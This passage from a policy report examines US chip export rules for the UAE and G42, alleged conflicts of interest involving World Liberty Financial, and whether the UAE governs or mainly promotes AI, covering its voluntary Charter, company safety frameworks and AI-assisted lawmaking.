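| MGX | Licence needed; BIS intends to review applications favourably |
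| Everyone else, including state-owned corporations | Licence needed, unless BIS adds them to the list |

Just Security calls the resulting access for the Emirati government and G42 "near-unfettered", while the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) stresses the limits. Morgan Lewis describes the rule as a whole better, because the recipient and every end user must be on the list, and most Emirati companies aren't. Just Security is closer to the truth about G42, because BIS set no limit on quantity and did not repeat the security conditions of the earlier licences. But "near-unfettered" leaves out the expiry date, which gives G42 less than nine months of assured access. Other controls also still apply, and a listed company needs a licence if, for instance, it plans to use the chips for a prohibited weapons programme.

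The list doesn't name MBZUAI or TII, two Emirati developers of AI models. Either might qualify as a government agency, but BIS doesn't count state-owned corporations or organisations that merely receive government grants as agencies. They may therefore have to rent compute from a listed company or apply for approval. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide on an application, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS gives no role to the Defense and Energy departments, which normally review licence applications.

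BIS added that G42 and Core42 must apply to keep their status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April. Morgan Lewis points out that BIS never defined this phrase. (The firm also puts the expiry 270 days after 6 April, apparently by mistake, since that date is itself 270 days after the rule took effect.)

G42 has been looking for a way to qualify. In July the Wall Street Journal reported that it was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). By September it was in preliminary talks about an American majority shareholder and was also considering a new US entity, but had made no final decision, according to a report relayed by Eastmoney's *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026). Even after a sale of most of the shares, Sheikh Tahnoon could keep control through special voting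 rights or board seats. Because the test is undefined, the Commerce Department could accept or reject such an arrangement.

### The arguments for selling

Supporters argue that the UAE will build data centres anyway, so the United States should make sure they run on American technology. Chhabra, a Biden White House official, told Fortune that working with Microsoft "as an alternative to Huawei" was generally a positive development. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, whom the embassy quotes, expects Gulf data centres to help American AI spread faster than China's across the Middle East, Africa and South Asia. Microsoft and G42 have already agreed on a project in Kenya.

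The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, says the country is "all in on American tech". Critics reply that the UAE remains close to China. Axios reported in 2024 that the UAE and China still had military ties, and Just Security found no visible concessions on China or Russia in return for the July rule. G42's removal of Huawei equipment is good evidence that the United States can use chips to push China out. But G42 agreed to remove the equipment when it needed American permission for each shipment, which also supports keeping the licences.

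Gulf money and energy are another attraction. Brett McGurk, a former White House official, says he doesn't know how the United States could win the AI race without partners that have capital and ready access to power. McGurk now advises Cisco, a partner in Stargate UAE. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), which announced the July 2026 rule, noted that the UAE had reaffirmed its commitment to match its data-centre spending at home with investment in the United States. Just Security objects that it isn't clear what Washington got in return. The UAE had already made the investment commitment in May 2025.

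BIS also presented the change as a reward for an ally. It cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. These are reasonable grounds for closer military trade, which the rule also allows, but they are little evidence of whether G42 can keep chips and models secure. Israel and Saudi Arabia will probably ask for the same treatment, and refusing them would be awkward.

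### Diversion, theft and leverage

Chips sold to the UAE could be smuggled into China. The US Bureau of Industry and Security has an export control officer in the UAE and says it works closely with local authorities to prevent this. Large data centres are also easier to inspect than a chain of small resellers, and an auditor can count the machines.

Remote use is harder to detect. BIS requires a licence to ship advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company wherever it is, but a company that rents time on G42's machines doesn't import anything. Just Security argues that the July rule removed the limits on remote Chinese access, because those limits were conditions of the earlier licences. To address this, G42 is piloting a monitoring system called the Common Operating Picture. It uses cryptography to track the work on each cluster and checks in real time that only authorised customers are using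 it. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, has praised the system as a voluntary step.

If the system works as the embassy describes, American officials could learn more from it than from occasional inspections. But G42 runs it and could presumably change or drop it. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee object that G42 would help set the standards for its own purchases. A Chinese customer might also hide behind a company registered elsewhere, and accurate records of the account holder would then be of little use. A G42 spokesperson told Semafor in 2025 that the company's controls met and exceeded licence conditions and gave "verifiable assurance against diversion or misuse", but G42 no longer has to meet those conditions for new purchases.

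Al Kaissi, now chief executive of Core42, rejected the criticism of the July rule. He said the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). His criticism is fair when applied to claims that anyone in the UAE can now import chips freely. The objection about remote use is stronger, and an independent audit of the monitoring system would answer it better than an assurance from the company.

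Theft of model weights could do more damage than the loss of some chips, because a thief could run the stolen model anywhere. Just Security warns that American officials now have less visibility and less legal authority to prevent such theft. However, OpenAI and Microsoft have strong commercial reasons to protect their own models, and they run their own software in Abu Dhabi. The risk depends heavily on whether companies store the most advanced models there, which the July rule lets them decide.

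Critics also think the United States has given up leverage. Just Security describes control over compute as potentially one of the country's most valuable geopolitical assets in the coming years. The United States keeps some leverage because G42's approval will lapse in April unless BIS acts, data centres need new chips every few years, and a later administration could rewrite the rule. But that administration couldn't easily recover chips already in Abu Dhabi, so American leverage will shrink as G42's stock grows.

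Nearly all the supporters' arguments are for selling chips, which the licence system already allowed. The July rule sped up sales, which matters when a licence takes months and a chip is out of date within a few years. But BIS could have approved shipments faster while keeping the limits on remote Chinese use. The evidence for selling to the UAE, especially to sites that American companies run, is much stronger than the evidence for dropping G42's security conditions.

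### World Liberty Financial

Some critics think President Trump's family business explains the policy. Trump and his sons launched World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, in September 2024 with Steve Witkoff, soon to be Trump's Middle East envoy, and Witkoff's sons. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Aryam Investment 1, a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon, had agreed four days before Trump's January 2025 inauguration to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty for $500 million. Of the first $250 million, about $187 million reportedly went to Trump family entities and $31 million to entities linked to Witkoff. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel took two of the five seats on World Liberty's board.

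In May 2025 World Liberty announced a second deal, in which MGX would use World Liberty's USD1 to pay for a $2 billion investment in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. USD1 is a stablecoin, a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem for a dollar. The issuer holds dollars or safe securities in reserve and keeps the interest, so it earns money for as long as customers hold the tokens. Senate Banking Democrats cite a Bloomberg estimate that a 4 per cent return on the $2 billion would bring in $80 million a year, about $30 million of it for the Trump family.

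Some of these facts are better supported than others. World Liberty itself announced the Binance payment. *State of WLFI* (WLFireside, 2026), a newsletter hostile to the company, reports that World Liberty told a federal court in August 2026 that its ownership chain included two investment vehicles leading to the UAE. The filing gave no percentages, so the 49 per cent and the $500 million still rest on press reports.

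The claim that the money influenced chip policy is an inference based mainly on timing. Senate Banking Democrats list ten decisions that helped the UAE after the World Liberty purchase, from the May 2025 chip deal to a presidential pardon for Binance's founder. Officials had other possible motives. The Biden administration had already licensed chips for the UAE, and the war with Iran gave Trump a new reason to reward the country. G42 also waited ten months after the reported purchase for its 35,000 chips, and Humain, a Saudi company, got the same number at the same time. The July rule fits the critics' theory better because it favoured the UAE over Saudi Arabia and gave MGX special treatment. None of this shows what officials discussed, but a serious conflict of interest can exist without an explicit trade.

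In February 2026 a group of House Democrats asked the Commerce Department's acting inspector general to find out whether the White House or the department had decided to approve the chips, and whether career experts had objected. In July Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the new rule, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Neither request has led to published findings.

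Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections. Days later, an interviewer for *60 Minutes* asked Trump whether foreign investors were buying influence through World Liberty. He replied "I don't know", much as he had in February when asked about the Emirati stake, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Asked if Foreign Investors Are Buying Influence* (2026). The company and the White House deny any conflict of interest, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) reports. When Democrats take control in January, their committee chairs will be able to subpoena documents and witnesses, about three months before G42's approval is due to expire.

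## Does the UAE govern AI or mainly promote it?

The UAE does both, but so far it has done much more to promote AI than to restrain it. Its general principles for AI are voluntary, and the binding rules that affect AI come mostly from data protection law, which exempts the government. The government is also unusually eager to use AI itself. Since 2025 it has announced a system for drafting laws with AI, an AI adviser in the Cabinet, and a plan to move half of government operations to AI agents. Officials present these projects as a better way to govern, while critics say a government with few outside checks is trusting an unreliable technology with public power.

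### The case for light rules

Al Olama described the official attitude in his foreword to the UAE Government's 2031 strategy. He wrote that being the country best prepared for AI takes more than laws that respond to change; it means "proactively changing the world first". At a Fortune conference in Abu Dhabi in November 2023, he compared overregulating AI to the Ottoman ban on the printing press, which he blamed for holding the Middle East back. Historians doubt that the sultans ever banned printing outright, but the comparison shows that he worries more about regulating AI too much than too little.

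The argument for flexible rules is that a detailed law written for this year's systems may not fit next year's. The consultancy PwC, which is working with the government on AI-assisted lawmaking, calls the older approach "regulate-and-forget". The World Economic Forum's *The Regulatory Frontier* (2025), produced with the UAE Cabinet's General Secretariat, argues that flexible and trusted rules help new technology to spread. A small state can also try out rules before it fixes them, and the government promised in the strategy to test its governance ideas in industry pilots.

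This is a good argument for keeping rules short and revising them often, but a weaker one for leaving them unenforced, because a regulator can enforce even a general rule with penalties.

One of the two main promises in the strategy's eighth objective, on governance and regulation, was a national review of data management, ethics, cybersecurity, foreign legislation and global risks from AI. The government assigned the review to Al Olama's AI and Blockchain Council and set no deadline.

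The UAE government also wanted to turn a February 2018 governance roundtable in Dubai, attended by more than 100 experts, into a permanent intergovernmental panel on AI. President Macron of France had just proposed an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and the UAE hoped to build it with him. The panel was meant to help governments and companies understand AI and to give future regulation a more "enforceable" basis. France and Canada launched the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, but the UAE was not a founding member.

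### The Charter and the binding rules beside it

In July 2024, Al Olama's office issued *The UAE Charter for the Development & Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which has twelve principles.

| Principle | What the text asks for |
|---|---|
| 1. Human-machine ties | AI development that puts human well-being and progress first |
| 2. Safety | Compliance with "the highest safety standards"; encouragement to change or remove risky systems |
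| 3. Algorithmic bias | Fair and inclusive technology, without discrimination |
| 4. Data privacy | Privacy as a top priority, although AI needs data |
| 5. Transparency | A clear understanding of how systems operate and decide |
| 6. Human oversight | Human judgment to correct errors and biases |
| 7. Governance and accountability | Ethical and transparent use |
| 8. Technological excellence | Global leadership through innovation |
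| 9. Human commitment | AI that serves the public good and protects fundamental rights |
| 10. Peaceful coexistence | No harm to human security or fundamental rights |
| 11. Awareness | Fair access to AI and its benefits for everyone |
| 12. Treaties and laws | Compliance with international treaties and local law |

None of the Charter's principles is binding. The government calls it a "guiding framework", and the text includes no enforcer, penalty or complaints procedure. The safety principle doesn't specify which standards it refers to, and the twelfth principle refers to laws that already apply. The eighth states a national ambition and doesn't restrict anyone. A summary on the government's portal, *The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, lists investment and a better position in global rankings among the expected outcomes.

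Al Olama said at the Charter's launch that the UAE ensures "the best forms of protection" for people's rights, according to Zawya's *The Artificial Intelligence Office launches the UAE Charter*. The Charter provides no means of protecting them. The law firm Pinsent Masons suggested in *UAE launches AI charter with focus on human wellbeing* that businesses evaluate whether the principles apply to them, which asks less of businesses than the advice that usually follows a new law.

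The main binding rules concern personal data. A 2021 federal law gives people rights over their data, including a right to object to some fully automated decisions, but it exempts government bodies that handle personal data and data held by the security and judicial authorities. The government had not issued the implementing regulations by 2025, so the period for companies to comply had not begun.

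Two financial free zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and Abu Dhabi Global Market, have their own data protection laws and commissioners. In 2023 the DIFC added a regulation on autonomous systems. Companies that use such systems to process personal data must tell people about it and meet requirements on fairness, security and accountability, with further duties for high-risk uses. This is the closest thing in the UAE to a binding AI rule, but it covers only companies under the DIFC's law. Latham & Watkins' *AI in the UAE* (2025) surveys the strategies and sector guidelines from several authorities that apply to AI developers and users elsewhere in the UAE.

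### What G42 and TII promised on safety

G42 and TII made more specific promises at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists both among the 16 organisations that signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each signatory agreed to publish a framework before a summit in France in early 2025, explaining how it would measure severe risks, which risks it would consider intolerable, and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level.

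G42 (2025) published its framework on 6 February 2025, days before the French summit, and promised to test models throughout their life for two dangerous abilities, one biological and one cyber. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes the definitions. A model crosses the biological threshold if it could help someone with only introductory biology experience develop a weapon, or help design much more damaging new weapons. It crosses the cyber threshold if it could automate powerful attacks that cause "critical damage". G42 lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as possible additions.

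G42 assigns each model one of four levels of deployment safeguards and one of four levels of security, depending on its risk. At the second deployment level, G42 monitors use in real time and filters prompts. The third adds adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave, and a gradual release. At the lowest security level, G42 may release a model openly, while at the third it encrypts the model and requires more than one party to authorise access. METR also found conditions for halting deployment and development. An internal board oversees these measures, and G42 promised yearly outside reviews and transparency reports.

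As a written document, G42's framework compares well with others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. G42 came third with 24 per cent, behind Anthropic (34) and OpenAI (33), and the median was 18. Only Anthropic scored higher on governance. But the researchers disclose that they worked for SaferAI, which had helped G42 write the framework. METR had helped too, so neither group is a fully independent judge. The researchers also assessed only what the companies had written, and they warn that a company may not follow its own framework.

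There is less evidence that G42 uses its safety framework. Fast Company Middle East's *G42 unveils frontier AI Safety Framework to strengthen AI governance* presents the company's X-Risks Leaderboard as the framework put into practice. A leaderboard can show that G42 tests models, but not whether a bad result ever delayed a release or led to tighter security.

TII missed the deadline to publish a safety framework, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed it among the signatories without one in December 2025. This was common. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight such signatories out of what were by then 20. But TII releases the weights of its Falcon models, and a developer can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. The danger is probably low because Falcon models are small by current standards, and TII could have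 made that case in a framework.

### How AI-assisted lawmaking would work

On 14 April 2025 the Cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office within its General Secretariat. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the office will lead work on a national database that links federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services. AI would use the database to track daily how laws affect people and the economy, follow legislation abroad, find gaps and contradictions, and suggest amendments.

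The government explained the idea further in a white paper that it wrote with PwC and Presight, a G42 company, and launched at Davos in January 2026 (UAE Legislation, *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper*, 2026). The central proposal is a "digital twin", a live digital copy of the whole legal system in which officials could simulate the economic and social effects of a change. AI would assist legislators, but humans would still make the decisions "at every critical point". Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime* adds that the system would draft legislation within human-set limits for people to review, then measure whether the law was working.

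Suppose one law requires pharmacies to keep every prescription on paper, while a newer law lets doctors issue prescriptions electronically. The database links both laws to the pharmacy licensing procedure and relevant court cases. The software detects the conflict, finds that pharmacists are printing electronic prescriptions just to file them, and drafts an amendment that deletes the paper requirement. It also estimates how much time pharmacies would save.

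A government lawyer then reads the draft, notices that courts have insisted on signed originals in controlled-drug cases, and adds an exception. The amendment goes to the ministerial council chaired by Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, which reviews legislation before the Cabinet does, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*. The Cabinet approves it, the advisory federal council can comment, and the country's rulers enact it. Afterwards the software checks whether pharmacies are complying and whether records are going missing. If there is a problem, officials can issue guidance or start another amendment.

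The process works only if the lawyer has time to find the mistake. If the software produced ten times as many amendments for the same number of lawyers, each draft would get a tenth of the attention.

The Cabinet forecast that the system would accelerate lawmaking "by up to 70 percent" by reducing the work of research, drafting, evaluation and enactment. It gave no baseline, method or test results for this figure, and the figure's meaning is unclear. If a law now takes ten months, a 70 per cent cut in time would reduce that to three months, while a 70 per cent increase in speed would reduce it to almost six. In the white paper, the government ranks "legislative coherence and clarity" above faster law. That is a more sensible aim, though the 70 per cent figure has attracted more attention.

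### The AI adviser and what is running in 2026

In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet in January 2026, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025). The system would also advise the boards of federal bodies and government companies, and is supposed to provide immediate analysis and support decisions. Middle East AI News' *AI advisors for all UAE government* reports that the decision followed successful trials with the Cabinet.

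The UAE's National Artificial Intelligence System seems to be in place. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* describes it in the present tense as an adviser on all federal, ministerial and government-company boards, and Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* dates its deployment on federal boards to January 2026. Neither account gives an example of its advice or of a decision it changed.

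In April 2026 the government announced that within two years 50 per cent of its sectors, services and operations would move to *agentic AI*, software that carries out a series of actions by itself. The Cabinet approved a first list of services the next month, according to a second Dubai Media Office page titled *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*.

| Project | Reported as done | Still a plan or forecast |
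|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted lawmaking | Cabinet approval of the office; a white paper | The full digital twin; lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster |
| AI adviser | Trials with the Cabinet; seats on federal boards | Better policy as a result |
| Agentic AI | Approval of the first list of services | Half of government within two years |
| Federal Authority for AI and Data | Announcement in June 2026, with Al Olama as head | Rules, inspections and penalties |

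The agentic plan fits poorly with the promise of human control. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* reports that Sheikh Mohammed praised systems that can act "without human intervention" and said the government would judge ministers partly on how fast they adopt the new standards. An official who stops a faulty system could therefore appear to be falling behind. In the announcement, the government promises continuous assessment of performance and impact but sets a target only for adoption.

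### Errors, outside scrutiny and surveillance

Vincent Straub, a researcher at Oxford, told the Financial Times in April 2025 that AI models still invent facts and aren't reliable enough to trust with lawmaking. Mistakes in a statute can be hard to spot, because text with a wrong cross-reference or a missing exception looks much like correct legal text. Bias is another risk. Nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, and many low-paid migrant workers have reason to avoid complaining about an employer. Software that used complaints and court cases to measure the effects of labour law could therefore rate a bad rule as working well.

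Human drafters make mistakes too, and a program that compares every law with every other could find contradictions that people have missed for years. The dispute is mainly about who would notice when the program is wrong. No elected body in the UAE can refuse a law, whereas in many countries an elected parliament can reject a bill, and opposition parties and newspapers look for its flaws. The UAE government says an authorised person decides at each critical point, but that person works for the same leaders who ordered the system.

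The bodies that oversee AI are close to the people who promote it. Sheikh Tahnoon's AI council in Abu Dhabi helps regulate the technology, and the chief executive of his company G42 was still a member in October 2025, according to The National's *President Sheikh Mohamed reconstitutes Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* (2025). At federal level, the new authority for AI and data could become the regulator that the Charter lacks, since its remit includes AI oversight, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). But its head, Al Olama, would then have to regulate a technology he has promoted for nine years.

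Rights groups and security researchers have long worried that the state uses digital technology against its critics. In 2016 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found an attempt to infect the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist, with the Israeli spyware Pegasus. The group thought the UAE government was probably responsible. The authorities arrested Mansoor in 2017, and a court later sentenced him to ten years in prison. In 2019 Reuters reported that former American intelligence officers had helped the UAE hack the phones of activists and journalists. That December the New York Times, citing American officials, described the messaging app ToTok as an Emirati spying tool. The Associated Press used company records to link the app to G42.

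In response to the Reuters report, Anwar Gargash, then minister of state for foreign affairs, said the UAE had a cyber capability but did not target Americans or friendly countries. His denial did not cover the country's own dissidents. One of ToTok's creators denied that the app was for spying.

None of this shows that the government uses the lawmaking system or the AI adviser to watch anyone. But tracking daily how laws affect people would require combining records from many public services. In April 2026, the Cabinet approved a policy that lets government bodies collect data once and share it, and promised to safeguard privacy. Because the federal data law exempts the government, residents must rely largely on officials to keep that promise.

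### What evidence would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence that the UAE governs AI would be a binding AI rule from the new federal authority, followed by a published decision against a powerful organisation. A fine for a small start-up would prove little. If the authority stopped a faulty system at a ministry or a G42 company and gave its reasons, it would be much harder to argue that the UAE mainly promotes AI.

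For the safety commitments, G42 could publish its test results for a named model and any safeguards it added as a result. It promised yearly reports, which implies that the first was due around February 2026. TII could publish the framework it promised in Seoul.

The lawmaking system would be easy to check if the government released a few complete examples, each with the software's first draft, the reviewers' corrections, the final law, and how long the process took compared with similar laws before 2025. The corrections would reveal the most, because a record with none would suggest that the reviewers had approved whatever the software wrote.
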